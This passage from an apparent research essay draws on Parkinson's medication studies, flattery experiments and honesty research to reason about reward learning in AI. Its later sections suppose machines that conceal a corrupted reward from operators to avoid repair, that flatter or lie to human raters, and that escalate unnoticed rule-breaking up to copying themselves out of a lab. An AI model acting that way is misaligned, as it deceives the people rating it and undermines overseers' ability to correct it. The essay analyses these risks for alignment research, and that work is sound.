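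Later results are mixed. *A network model of basal ganglia* describes an experiment by Bodi and colleagues in which patients who had never taken medication were more sensitive to punishment than recently medicated ones, as Frank's account predicts. But *Dopaminergic Drugs Modulate Learning Rates and Perseveration in Parkinson's Patients* (Rutledge, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2009) found that the drugs changed learning only from positive outcomes. *Effects of dopamine on reinforcement learning and consolidation in Parkinson's disease* did not reproduce the 2004 result. *Disrupted reward processing in Parkinson's disease*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between patients on and off medication, but it could pool only four studies that compared them.

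All the patients in Frank's experiment took levodopa, and only some also took a dopamine agonist, whereas the new compulsions mostly affect people on agonists. Missing dopamine dips are a plausible cause of those compulsions, but nobody has established the connection.

### How many patients change

Doctors group compulsive gambling, sex, buying and eating as *impulse control disorders*. In *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease* (Weintraub, Koester and Potenza, 2010), interviewers assessed 3,090 patients without knowing which drugs the patients took. The researchers picked patients at random during scheduled visits to clinics in the United States and Canada, and a manufacturer supported the study, according to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*. Penn Medicine, where Weintraub worked, gives the overall rates. The figures for each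 disorder come from the news site MDedge's report on an earlier conference presentation of the study.

| Disorder | Taking an agonist | Not taking one |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive sexual behavior | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Pathological gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Any of the four | 17.1% | 6.9% |

Binge eating rose the most in relative terms and gambling the least. If missing dopamine dips were the only cause, we would expect the opposite, though the differences between disorders may be due to chance. A general increase in wanting, as in Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction, would explain the table at least as well.

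A single interview misses people whose disorder has ended or hasn't begun. *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Corvol and colleagues, 2018) followed 411 French patients with yearly interviews for up to five years. Of the 306 who had no disorder at the start, 94 developed one. After allowing for patients who left early, the researchers estimated a five-year risk of 46%. It was 52% for people who had ever taken an agonist and 12% for those who never had. The 12% estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 5% to 30%, because only four of the new cases had never taken one, according to MDedge.

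Higher doses and longer treatment each raised the risk independently. Levodopa had no strong association with the disorders.

### The drug, the disease and the person

Parkinson's disease damages the dopamine system, so it might cause compulsions even without medication. But *Screening for impulse control symptoms in patients with de novo Parkinson disease* (2013) compared 168 newly diagnosed, untreated patients with 143 healthy people and found similar rates of symptoms. Doctors have also seen impulse control disorders in people who took dopamine agonists for restless legs syndrome or fibromyalgia, according to Penn Medicine.

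Age is another complication, because doctors are more likely to give agonists to younger patients, who are also more prone to these disorders. The American Academy of Neurology's *Half of Those on Parkinson's Drugs May Develop Impulse Control Problems* (2018) warns that Corvol's figures may be too high because his patients were relatively young, at 62 on average. But youth doesn't easily explain why the risk rises with the dose and falls after patients stop taking the drugs. The advocacy group Public Citizen reviewed more than 80 studies, some of them randomized trials, and concluded, probably rightly, that the drugs cause the disorders.

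Some patients are more likely than others to develop these disorders. *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, a review, lists possible risk factors, including being male or young, having had such problems before the disease, an impulsive personality, and a personal or family history of substance abuse or bipolar disorder. Marín-Lahoz, Pagonabarraga and colleagues (2018) concluded that impulsivity makes the disorders worse but doesn't cause them. *Prognosis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, by Wirth, Goetsch and colleagues, compared 78 patients who had a disorder with 71 who had none despite more than a year on a substantial dose of an agonist. At the start, 42% of the first group and 12% of the second had psychiatric disorders. Over the next four years or so, 21% of the second group also developed an impulse control disorder.

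### Patients who overuse the medicine

In *dopamine dysregulation syndrome*, patients take more of their medicine than they need to move well. Staubo, Størset and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease*, note that these patients may press their doctors for extra doses even when their movement is under control. In *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, 9.4% of patients reported compulsive use of their medicine. Zhang, He and colleagues (2017) found compulsive use in 11.3% of 142 Chinese patients, more than any other compulsive behavior they measured. Not all of these people would have the full syndrome.

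The syndrome is closer to wireheading than compulsive gambling is, because the patient controls a drug that acts directly on the reward system and takes it for its own sake. It resembles drug addiction, but fear is also a motive. Stiffness and slowness return when a dose wears off, so a patient may take the next one early to avoid them.

According to the review of risk factors, the syndrome mostly follows high doses of levodopa or short-acting agonists, while the impulse control disorders are more typical of agonists in general. One possible reason is that the brain can clearly link taking a fast-acting pill to feeling its effect, whereas a drug that acts all day makes whatever else the patient is doing more appealing.

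### Whether patients notice, and whom they tell

For *Recognition, management, and patient perspectives of impulsive-compulsive disorders in Parkinson's disease*, Wolfschlag, Cedergren Weber and colleagues (2025) sent questionnaires to 170 Swedish patients who had reported compulsive behavior on a screening form. They analyzed 43 replies from people whose behavior had begun or worsened during treatment. These patients remembered being more preoccupied with sex, shopping and hobbies within six months of starting treatment, and with eating only later. They also reported more *punding*, the aimless repetition of simple actions. In Corvol's study, about 12 in 100 agonist users without a disorder developed one each year. New desires can therefore appear within months but often take years.

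Of the 43 patients, 24 had noticed on their own that their behavior might be related to the medicine. The proportion is probably lower among patients in general, since everyone in the study had already reported a change on a form. Only a third had received a warning when treatment began, so most had no chance to refuse the drug on the grounds that it might change what they wanted.

Patients can also know that a drug caused a desire without rejecting the desire. The questionnaire had no question about whether the new wants felt foreign. Laura Boylan, a neurologist quoted by the American Academy of Neurology, says some patients don't consider the behavior a problem at all. Some changes are hard to explain as an existing desire growing stronger. *A qualitative study exploring the clinical phenomenology and impact of hypersexuality* cites reports of patients whose sexual orientation changed or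 who developed unusual sexual interests.

About half of the Swedish patients had told their clinic, and only six of the 43 said that staff had asked. Wolfschlag and colleagues searched the hospital records of the 170 patients who had reported a compulsive behavior on the form, and found that 124 of those patients' records didn't mention one. Much of this silence is probably unintentional, since people who will answer a direct question on paper may never raise the subject in a short appointment about their tremor.

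Evidence of active concealment is weaker. Staubo and colleagues asked 42 patients on agonists and their caregivers, usually a partner or close relative, to fill in the same questionnaires separately. On the main questionnaire, 20 patients reported more trouble than their caregiver did, 17 reported less, and five gave matching scores. Three patients reported sexual behavior above the threshold for a disorder when their caregivers' answers did not indicate it. They speculate that people with the worst problems hide them at home, and possibly from doctors, out of shame or fear of losing the drug. An earlier Swiss study of 64 pairs found that patients reported less than their caregivers. Its patients had been ill for longer and had higher scores, so each result may be accurate for the patients studied.

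### When the drug stops

In Corvol's study, 30 patients with a disorder stopped taking agonists, and half were free of it after a year. Reducing the dose seems to help less. In an earlier analysis, Corvol, Artaud and colleagues (2017) reported that the disorders remained common even among patients who had cut their dose by more than half, but that the rate among those who stopped completely was no longer significantly higher than in people who had never taken an agonist.

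Wirth and colleagues found worse outcomes, with 54% of their affected patients still having a disorder after an average of 4.4 years. But doctors considered withdrawing the agonist in only 19% of these patients, so many of the others were presumably still taking it. Changing the treatment could also worsen movement, which became slower after an adjustment in 22% of the affected patients, compared with 9% of the others.

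Recovery over months suggests that the drug leaves behind either learned values that only new experience can correct or a lasting change in the dopamine system. If an agonist boosted wanting only while it was in the body, the new desires should fade within days of the last dose.

The slot machine example shows how the first of these would work. Once the drug is gone, negative errors regain their full effect and the value of a play falls from 0.45 toward −0.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value drops below zero after about a dozen plays on average. A patient who stays out of casinos avoids losing money but doesn't unlearn the desire this way.

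These studies measured whether the compulsions ended, but not whether people returned to their old goals. A patient who stops gambling has presumably not forgotten their family or their work, and the old goals may have been there all along but weaker than the new ones.

### A machine whose reward changes after training

An engineered learner that keeps learning while in use could go wrong in a similar way if a programmer edited its reward function badly or a fault corrupted it. Suppose a bug halves every penalty. The machine would then value the slot machine at

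0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = 0.25

instead of −0.2, and start taking gambles it used to avoid. This needs only learned value that follows reward, and unlike the cases of electrodes and drugs, it doesn't require the learner to find or want a new source of reward. Well-established goals would be little protection, because they didn't protect patients who had held theirs for forty years. Some learned goals may instead fail to follow the changed reward, as some animals' habits do.

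The particular desires would not carry over to a machine. People on dopamine agonists want food, sex and purchases because the human reward function already favors such things. A machine would be more likely to overdo whatever its own reward function favors, or whatever the penalties had kept in check before they were lost. Its operators would also have no reason to hesitate over a returning tremor, as doctors do when they reduce a patient's dose.

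The human rates are a poor guide to how many machines would be affected. About half of agonist users developed a disorder over five years, but they differed in dose, age and history. Copies of one system with the same bug and similar work would probably drift at about the same time. This might take only hours, since a machine's learning depends on how much experience it gets rather than how much time passes.

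Operators shouldn't count on the machine to report the change. Barely half of the Swedish patients linked the change to their medicine on their own, and a machine that judged its new goals by its new values might see nothing wrong with them. Even without shame, it might say nothing if nobody asked. If it understood that operators would repair it after it reported the change, it would also have a reason to hide the change, like a patient who fears losing the drug. It would be safer to test the machine directly and regularly, comparing its choices with its earlier ones.

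Repairing the reward function would probably not restore the old goals immediately, and the machine might do damage while it relearned them. Unlike neurologists, its operators could go back to a copy saved before the fault, but they would lose everything useful the machine had learned since.

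## Flattery and the pursuit of approval

Praise is a reward that other people control. A teacher praises good work in the hope of getting more of it, but can only praise work that looks good. A pupil can earn the praise by doing well or by influencing the teacher's opinion, and a machine rewarded by human ratings would have the same two options.

### When children start to flatter

Genyue Fu and Kang Lee (2007) asked children aged three to six to rate drawings with and without the artist in the room. University of Toronto Magazine's *When Flattery Rears Its Head* reports that three-year-olds gave the same ratings either way, while about half of the four-year-olds gave higher ratings when the artist was present. Five- and six-year-olds flattered strangers as well as people they knew, but praised people they knew more. *Diminished Social Motivation Negatively Impacts Reputation Management*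 (Chevallier, Molesworth and Happé, 2012) describes a follow-up in which six-year-olds inflated their ratings more for people they were likely to meet again.

Lee thinks the older children were making small social investments. A reader of the magazine asked whether they were just being kind, and a newer experiment gives that idea some support. In *Face Culture and Prosocial Value Conflict*, Sun, Du and Cui (2026) had 393 Chinese children aged four to eleven judge a clumsy painting as good or bad. When the artist was present and sighed about having worked hard and failed, 75.3% called it good. When the artist was absent and reportedly didn't care, 17.2% did. Compared with that second group, the odds of a false compliment were about eight times as high if the artist was absent but sad, and less than three times as high if the artist was present but indifferent. An absent artist can't think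 well of the child, so a wish for the artist's approval doesn't explain the larger effect. The children may still have wanted to look kind to the experimenter.

In a second study, with 236 children aged six to eleven, some of the artists hoped to win a competition. The experimenter explained that criticism might sadden such an artist but would give them a chance to improve the painting. At most 34.5% of the children lied in any condition. Lying also became less common with age, falling from 31.2% at six and seven to 13.8% at ten and eleven, whereas in the first study it had become more common. A child who cared only about the artist's immediate reaction should have lied about as often as before. However, the children may also have inferred from the explanation which answer the adults wanted.

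Flattery seems to depend partly on how much someone enjoys company. Chevallier and colleagues asked 36 boys aged 12 to 15, half of them autistic, to rate ten drawings from 1 to 7. A second experimenter then came in, said one of the drawings was hers, and asked for a new rating. The boys without autism raised their rating by one point on average, while the autistic boys' average barely changed. Across both groups, boys who got less pleasure from social situations flattered less (a correlation of −0.53), while their enjoyment of physical pleasures made almost no difference. The experiment can't rule out that the autistic boys instead had trouble predicting how a low rating would make her feel.

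### Children and chimpanzees with an audience

Engelmann, Herrmann and Tomasello (2012), in *Five-Year Olds, but Not Chimpanzees, Attempt to Manage Their Reputations*, gave 96 children a sheet to fill with five stickers. In the stealing task, the child got only four stickers, and the fifth lay on a sheet meant for somebody else. In the helping task, the child got a spare sticker and could keep it or leave it for the next child. The experimenter left the room, and each child was either alone or with an unfamiliar, slightly older child who had been told to watch.

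The researchers also tested 14 chimpanzees, which could pull a rope to move food toward another chimpanzee or out of its reach. A high-ranking male watched half the sessions.

| Behavior | Watched | Not watched |
|---|---|---|
| Children stole | 4% | 24% |
| Children helped | 28% | 11% |
| Chimpanzees stole | 20% | 23% |
| Chimpanzees helped | 34% | 36% |

The children's difference in helping could be due to chance, but the difference in stealing probably isn't. The comparison with chimpanzees is not entirely fair, because a child who stole gained a sticker, while a chimpanzee that "stole" only moved the food to where neither animal could eat it. If the species difference is real, ordinary reward learning is not enough to make an animal care about its reputation. The animal would also need a social drive or an ability to think about what others think of it.

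Children of about five will also lie to look better. *Being honest won't pay* (2025) describes an experiment in which they divided stickers with an anonymous child and kept the larger share. When another child asked how many they had given away, they exaggerated. They evidently cared more about seeming generous than being generous. The study found that children don't begin to predict this kind of lying in others until about seven, so a learner may not need to understand its judges well before it starts to mislead them.

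### Praise for being smart

Li Zhao and colleagues (2017) tested whether praise can encourage cheating. They recruited 150 three-year-olds and 150 five-year-olds in eastern China, according to UC San Diego's *Kids Praised for Being Smart Are More Likely to Cheat*. The children guessed whether a hidden card was higher or lower than 6. In a practice round, the experimenter told every child that the guess was right. Some children also heard "You are so smart", some heard "You did very well this time", and the rest got no praise.

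Three correct guesses out of six would win a prize. The experimenter told each child that two of their first five guesses were right, so the prize depended on the last card. After the child promised not to peek, the experimenter left the room, and a hidden camera recorded what happened. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Praising Kids’ Smarts May Lead to Cheating*, nearly 60% of the children praised as smart peeked, compared with just over 40% in each of the other groups.

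Science News' *Telling children they’re smart could tempt them to cheat* describes a second experiment in which the same researchers told some children that they had a reputation for being smart. These children also peeked more than children told they were known for being clean or told nothing about their reputation. Zhao thinks the children felt pressure to live up to the label. Gail Heyman, another researcher, suggests feeling superior may also have made them think they were above the rules.

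A good reputation doesn't always have this effect. *The Emergence of Lying for Reputational Concerns in 5-Year-Olds* (2021) cites an experiment in which five-year-olds cheated less after hearing that they had a positive reputation to maintain. The effect may depend on what the reputation is for. A child can keep a reputation for being smart by giving right answers, and peeking is an easy way to get them.

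### Measuring approval as reward

Children work for approval, but their behavior doesn't show that the brain processes approval like other rewards. Keise Izuma and colleagues (2008) scanned people's brains while they gambled for money and while they read descriptions of themselves that they believed came from strangers. Money and favorable descriptions both increased activity in overlapping areas of the striatum. This supports the idea that approval is a reward, but not that it is an innate one, because people learn to want money.

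Björn Lindström and colleagues (2021) examined whether approval also shapes behavior the way reward does. They studied more than a million social media posts by over 4,000 people, using a model adapted from research on how fast animals work for food. In such a model, posting again soon takes effort, but waiting means forgoing likes. If the effort cost of waiting τ days is C/τ, and a person collects R̄ likes a day on average, the total cost of the wait is

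C/τ + R̄τ

This is lowest when τ = √(C/R̄), so someone who starts to get four times as many likes should wait half as long between posts. People can adjust the wait gradually by trial and error, without doing the calculation. The model fit the timing of real posts, and in a separate experiment people posted sooner when they were getting more likes.

Likes can also affect what people say. William Brady and colleagues (2021) used software to detect moral outrage in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Users whose outrage had received more likes and shares than usual tended to express more of it afterward. The day-to-day effect was small, and the tweets alone could not show what caused it. But in experiments on a simulated Twitter, people learned to choose outraged posts when those earned more likes. The researchers measured words, so the users may have learned to please their audience by sounding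 angrier without becoming angrier.

### Why judges get yes-men

Flattery works partly because people enjoy it even when they notice it. In *Sincere praise and flattery* (2023), participants considered flattery less reliable than sincere praise, but it still made them happier than the control feedback did. *Virtual Bystanders in a Language Lesson* (2015) cites a meta-analysis in which flattery improved people's opinion of the flatterer, and several experiments in which people thought better of even a computer that flattered them.

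A boss who dislikes flattery can still encourage it by accident. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) explains how. Suppose a manager asks an employee to estimate how many units a new product will sell. No sales figures exist yet, so the manager judges the estimate by comparing it with their own. This is a reasonable way to detect laziness, because a careless estimate will usually be further from the manager's than a careful one.

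Suppose an employee's research gives an estimate of 100 units, but the employee finds out that the manager expects 140. If the two estimates are equally reliable, the best combined estimate is 120. But the employee's pay depends on agreeing with the manager, so the employee reports 140, and the manager learns nothing new. If the employee had no idea what the manager expected, their best guess at the manager's figure would be their own estimate, so even a self-interested employee would report it honestly.

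In Prendergast's model, stronger incentives make employees work harder but also conform more. A company may therefore do better if it ties pay less closely to a manager's opinion, even though its employees will then put in less effort.

Field studies suggest that flattery brings rewards among company leaders too. James Westphal and Ithai Stern (2007) surveyed directors of large American companies and found that those who ingratiated themselves with colleagues were more likely to get seats on other boards. The benefit was smaller for women and ethnic minorities. Sun Hyun Park, Westphal and Stern (2011) found that chief executives who received more flattery and agreement were more confident in their own judgment and less likely to change strategy when their company did badly. These are correlations in survey data, and confident executives may attract more flattery.

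False praise can also discourage children from trying harder tasks. In *Association Between Children’s Theory of Mind and Responses to Insincere Praise* (2018), Japanese children heard stories about a teacher who praised a pupil after a failure. They responded happily to the praise and rated the performance higher, but they were less willing to take on a harder task than when the teacher did not comment on the failure.

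### Approval reward

Steven Byrnes uses the term *approval reward* for a proposed innate human reward for being thought well of by people one cares about. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) pairs it with *sympathy reward*, which is pleasure at thinking a friend is happy and displeasure at thinking a friend is suffering. Approval reward arises when the friend's feelings are about oneself. Sympathy reward could explain why children lied for a sad artist who wasn't there, and approval reward could explain why they lied more when the artist was in the room.

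In Byrnes's model of the brain, innate circuits respond to what a person is thinking, so imagined approval can produce some reward too. A teenager wearing jeans their friends admire can feel a little of that reward alone in front of a mirror. Byrnes thinks people constantly get reward from imagined approval, and that it is the source of pride and of much of their self-image. He also thinks approval reward makes people helpful and willing to follow social norms, but can lead them to take credit, dodge blame and flatter.

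Nobody has identified the brain cells that would produce approval reward. People might instead learn to value approval the way they learn to value money, because others who like them give them food, help and company. The experiments with children, brain scans and social media fit either account. A brain-like AI that depended on people could learn to value approval this way even if its builders gave it no social drive.

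### Looking honest and being honest

Byrnes imagines programmers who give a machine approval reward and make it care about the opinion of one honest person, Hugh. They can choose Hugh, but they have little control over which of his preferences the machine learns to satisfy. Hugh might approve of a convincing bluff as well as a truthful answer, just as the grading program sometimes passes bad work. Byrnes therefore expects the machine to learn to make a good impression on Hugh, and to lie or cheat if that helps.

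He argues that seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest. A machine that talks to Hugh has to predict what he will do next, and his immediate reaction depends on how honest the machine seems. Whether it is actually honest may make no visible difference until much later, if ever.

A small calculation shows how accurate Hugh would have to be. Let him give 1 for a pleasing answer, 0.4 for an unwelcome truth, and −2 for a lie that he catches. If he catches a fraction p of pleasing lies, such a lie earns on average

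(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−2) = 1 − 3p

This is more than 0.4 whenever p is below 0.2. If Hugh caught one lie in ten, pleasing lies would earn 0.7 on average, so he would train the machine to lie even though he punished every lie he caught.

Punishing lies later doesn't help much if the machine discounts the future. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a penalty of 100 that arrives 500 steps after the lie is worth only about 0.7 when the machine chooses whether to lie. The machine would also have to work out which of its many earlier statements had caused the penalty.

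Programmers might hope that the machine would learn honest ways to win approval first, so that they could freeze its values before it discovered dishonest ways. Byrnes doubts that sincere goodness would come first. Fu and Lee's three-year-olds seem to be a counterexample, since they were candid before they learned to flatter. But they may have been candid only because they hadn't yet noticed that the artist's presence mattered, and most children lose that candor within two or three years. Freezing the machine's values at the same stage would preserve its candor without committing it to honesty, and would stop it from learning other values it needed.

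### Two routes to pride

Byrnes sees more hope in getting a machine to take pride in honesty. He describes two ways to acquire pride, using the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. In the "person-first" route, people whom Bob admires love wine, so he takes it up and enjoys their real or imagined approval. In the "desire-first" route, Bob already loves wine. He comes to like and admire others who love it, and becomes proud of being the sort of person they would admire.

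The person-first route has the same problem as Hugh, because Bob could win his friends' approval by bluffing about vintages. The desire-first route starts with something Bob likes whether or not anyone is impressed. For a machine, Byrnes suggests starting with a dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding. The machine might then come to admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and take pride in doing the same. Byrnes thinks he became scrupulous about honesty in roughly this way.

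But an agent can want to know the truth without wanting to tell it. A con artist, for example, needs accurate information, and Byrnes accepts that any goal-seeking machine would try to avoid confusion. His proposal therefore depends on the step from enjoying understanding to taking pride in sharing it, and he is still unsure how that step works in people. He calls the arrangement convoluted and admits he may like it partly because it is familiar. There is better evidence for the person-first route, since Brady's users and Prendergast's employees both adapt to what other people reward.

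Byrnes would still include approval from real people, partly because the machine is supposed to share what it learns with them. He hopes pride would keep it honest when nobody could catch it lying, but he doesn't expect this to happen automatically.

### A machine rewarded by human ratings

An engineered learner rewarded by human ratings could become a flatterer without an innate social drive, because the ratings would train it directly, as likes seem to train people who post on social media. It would very probably learn to give the answer that pleased its raters even when a different answer was better. The problem should be smallest where raters can check the work immediately, such as by running a program, and largest for advice, forecasts and research plans. Language models are a different kind of system that first learns by imitating text, but Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that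 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did.

The machine would also lack some of what limits flattery in people. Older children told an artist the truth when it would help the artist, probably in part because they cared how the artist did in the competition. A machine rewarded only by the artist's reaction would have no such reason. It might also give more weight to what it had learned about a person's tastes over thousands of conversations than to anything the person had asked for. It could learn to predict a rater's opinions much better than most employees can predict a manager's, and in Prendergast's model that knowledge removes the incentive to be honest.

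Developers could hide the raters' opinions from the machine, or have several people with different views rate each answer. Either would make it harder to tell each rater what they wanted to hear, but the machine could still exploit mistakes that most raters share, such as trusting a confident tone. Developers could also wait to see how the advice turned out before rating it. This would catch more errors but slow learning. Byrnes also warns that a machine that wants people to be pleased in the long run has a reason to change the people. It could raise its future ratings by giving better advice, or by gradually persuading raters to want what it already provides.

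## Honesty when nobody is watching

Flattery suggests that people will mislead others to win approval, but people also return extra change to a cashier or pay into an honesty box in an empty room. A child who wants praise for honesty might grow into an adult who simply dislikes lying, and a machine that wanted approval might develop the same way. This hope depends on how honest people are when nobody is watching.

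### Private die rolls

Fischbacher and Heusi (2008) asked people to roll a die in private and report the number. A report of 1 to 5 earned that many Swiss francs, and a 6 earned nothing. Nobody else could see the die, so anyone who cared only about money would have reported a 5. Honest people would report each number about a sixth of the time, so researchers can measure lying across a group even though they can't tell which individuals lied.

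Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies of this kind, covering 44,390 people in 47 countries. On their scale, a group scores 0 if it earns what honest people would earn on average, and 1 if everyone claims the maximum. The average score was 0.234. If the maximum payment were $1, honest people would earn about 50 cents each, and these people would have taken home

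50 + 0.234 × 50 ≈ 62 cents

Participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Raising the stakes to as much as $50 made almost no difference. They were also about as honest when lying took money from the experimenter as when it took money from another participant, so sympathy for a victim can't explain most of this honesty.

A score of 0.234 could mean that about a quarter of people lie whenever it pays and the rest never do, or that many people lie a little. Some people evidently do lie a little, because in almost all the experiments with six possible outcomes, people reported the second-highest amount more than a sixth of the time. Someone who rolls a 6 and claims a 4 instead of a 5 gives up one franc, presumably to look more honest.

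Abeler and colleagues can reproduce these patterns with a simple model. Someone who reports an amount r gets a benefit of

r − kΛ(r) if the report is true

r − c − kΛ(r) if it is a lie

Λ(r) is the share of people reporting r who are lying, so it measures how suspicious the report looks. k is how much the person dislikes looking like a liar, and c is how much they dislike lying itself. When we hope that honesty becomes part of a person, we are hoping that c is large.

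In one of the researchers' own experiments, people drew from an urn. When the share of winning draws was raised from 10% to 60%, a winning report became less suspicious, and the share of people who lied to win rose by almost 30 percentage points. In another, a computer made the draw, so the researchers could look up the truth afterward, and people exaggerated less. Neither change should have mattered if people only disliked lying. But if they only cared about looking honest, the model often predicts that everyone would give the same report, which never happened in the 90 studies. People seem both to dislike lying and to care about looking honest.

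### Lost wallets

In *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019), research assistants handed in 17,303 wallets at banks, hotels, post offices and other public places in 40 countries. Each assistant told an employee that they had found the wallet in the street, asked the employee to take care of it, and left. The wallets were transparent card cases containing a key, a grocery list and business cards with the owner's email address. Some also held the local equivalent of $13.45.

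Employees contacted the owner about 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tried a larger sum, $94.15. There, the reporting rate was 46% with no money, 61% with the small sum and 72% with the large one. A sample of 299 people predicted the opposite pattern, expecting 73% of Americans to report a wallet without money and 55% to report one with the largest sum.

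The effect of money did not depend much on security cameras, bystanders or US state laws on lost property, so fear of getting caught doesn't seem to explain it. Employees were 9.2 percentage points less likely to report a wallet without a key. A key is useful only to the owner, so some of the employees' honesty came from concern for that person. In surveys, people said keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money. If so, the c in Abeler's model can grow with the amount at stake.

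However, the assistant had seen the employees take the wallet and could have come back, so they were not really unobserved. Ethics Unwrapped's *Lost wallet found honesty* suggests that the assistant's apparent honesty may also have prompted them to be honest. Neither influence applies to a person who finds a wallet alone on an empty street. Average reporting rates ranged from 14% to 76% between countries. Innate reward functions presumably differ much less than that, so honesty must depend heavily on what people learn from those around them, although some of the gap may reflect how readily employees use email.

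### Seeming fair

Daniel Batson's experiments are less encouraging. In the first study reported in *In a Very Different Voice* (Batson, 1997), 20 students each assigned one task to themselves and another to a second participant. One task offered a chance to win $30 in a raffle, and the other was dull and offered nothing. The second participant would never learn that a student had assigned the tasks. Sixteen students gave themselves the raffle task.

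Batson then told another 20 students that most people thought it fairest to give both participants an equal chance, and gave them a coin. Ten flipped it, and nine of them took the better task. A fair coin would produce at least nine wins in ten flips only about 1% of the time, so some of the students almost certainly ignored the result.

*Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* (Sie, 2015) reports that the students who took the better task after flipping the coin rated the morality of their choice at 7.11 on a scale from 1 to 9, while those who hadn't used the coin rated theirs at 3.56. In a later version, the experimenters labeled the sides of the coin so that nobody could be confused about which side had won, and secretly watched through a gap in a covered window. Students who lost the flip and took the better task anyway still rated themselves higher than those who took it without flipping,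 at 5.56 against 3.89. When students believed that the other participant would learn how they had decided, 80% flipped the coin, but just as many ended up with the better task, so the audience only made them appear fairer.

Putting a mirror in the room made the coin flippers fair, but only when the experimenters had mentioned a moral standard beforehand, according to *Moral Hypocrisy*, a 1999 paper by Batson's group. Without that reminder, students facing a mirror tended to change the standard instead. Four of 14 said the most moral choice was to give themselves the better task.

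Sie doubts that taking the better task is wrong. Someone who kneels to help with spilled groceries and spots a bracelet doesn't have to toss a coin for it with a stranger who arrives a moment later. By raising the question of fairness, the experimenters may have led students to endorse a principle they wouldn't normally accept. This is a good defense of the students who simply took the better task, but a weaker one of those who flipped a coin and then ignored the result.

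The groups were also very small. Batson's ten coin flippers would score 0.8 on Abeler's scale, compared with 0.234 for more than 44,000 people, so they are a poor guide to how often people cheat. They are better evidence of how people who cheat can still think well of themselves.

### Diplomats who could ignore parking tickets

Until late 2002, diplomatic immunity let United Nations diplomats in New York ignore parking tickets without penalty. They left more than 150,000 unpaid in about five years. The city then began removing the diplomatic license plates of repeat offenders. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, compared diplomats from 149 countries before and after the change.

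| Country | Unpaid tickets per diplomat per year, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Nigeria | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Italy | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| Norway | 0 | 0 |
| Sweden | 0 | 0 |

Unpaid violations fell by about 98% overall, so most of these diplomats evidently needed the threat of a penalty, not just conscience, to follow the rules. But Norwegians and Swedes had no unpaid tickets even when nothing forced them to pay. Fisman and Miguel estimate that moving from Nigeria's level of corruption to Norway's is associated with about 80% fewer violations, which suggests that diplomats brought norms with them from home. Having no unpaid tickets did not always mean parking legally, since diplomats from Turkey and Oman often parked illegally but paid their fines.

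Diplomats also collected more unpaid tickets the longer they stayed in New York. The proportional increase was fastest among those from the least corrupt countries, although they started from a very low rate. Fisman and Miguel suggest that people grew bolder as they got away with it. A reward learner would do the same, because each free parking space raises the learned value of parking illegally and no penalty lowers it. This is the strongest evidence here against the hope that a learned norm will last without enforcement. However, it is evidence about impunity rather than privacy, because every ticket recorded the offense.

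### Pictures of eyes

Some psychologists have argued that even a picture of an audience makes people behave better. In an early study, people paid more for tea and coffee at a university honesty box when the picture above it showed eyes instead of flowers. *No evidence that a range of artificial monitoring cues influence online donations* describes this result but reports no such effect on online donations. According to the British Psychological Society, two meta-analyses, of 26 and 27 experiments, found no effect on generosity either. Rotella, Sparks and colleagues (2021) also failed to reproduce the effect in *No effect of ‘watching eyes’*.

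The effect may still exist for bad behavior. *Do ‘watching eyes’ influence antisocial behavior?* (2019) pooled 15 experiments with 2,035 people and found that images of eyes reduced antisocial behavior by 35%. In *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, Nettle (2022) agrees that the effect is fragile in economic games, but objects that the meta-analysis of generosity left out experiments in everyday settings. The dispute matters little for real observers, who can respond to what they see. It is a reason to be cautious about Batson's mirror finding, which also comes from small experiments with a subtle cue.

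### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Steven Byrnes thinks some people stay decent when no one could ever find out because human compassion comes from a *non-behaviorist* reward function, which depends partly on what the agent is thinking. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* contrasts this with a *behaviorist* reward function, such as a chess program's reward for winning, which depends only on the agent's outward actions and the state of the world.

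Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being, Omega, who offers him a button each day. Pressing it harms aliens so far away that nothing they do could ever affect him. On the first day, it would put a speck of dust in one alien's eye and save 100,000 people from HIV. He would press it. By the tenth day, it would destroy a planet of billions and get his spouse a small bubble tea. He would refuse, even though nobody would ever know.

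Byrnes compares himself with a laboratory machine that has a behaviorist reward function. The machine breaks a minor rule, nobody notices, and it gets its reward. It learns that breaking rules unnoticed brings reward, so it tries larger violations, and eventually it might copy itself out of the laboratory. Byrnes doesn't escalate because the thought of the aliens suffering produces a negative reward as real as the pain of a stubbed toe.

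The difference is easy to express as a sum. Suppose breaking a rule gains g, and the agent has a probability p of getting caught and losing L. Suppose also that the thought of breaking the rule costs it c. The expected reward is

g − pL − c

Suppose an agent gains 1 by breaking a rule and loses 20 if it is caught. With a behaviorist reward function, there is no penalty unless the agent is caught, so breaking the rule is worth −1 on average if the chance of getting caught is 10%, and +0.8 if it is 1%. If the agent also loses 2 whenever it breaks the rule, caught or not, breaking the rule is worth −1 even when the agent is certain to get away with it.

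Byrnes still has to explain why people don't lose their compassion with experience, as some diplomats seem to have lost their respect for parking rules. He proposes that the brain learns to recognize people from sights, sounds and touch, and updates this recognition only when someone is physically present. Thinking about someone who is absent still triggers the recognition but doesn't change it. Getting away with harming absent people therefore doesn't teach most of us to stop caring about them.

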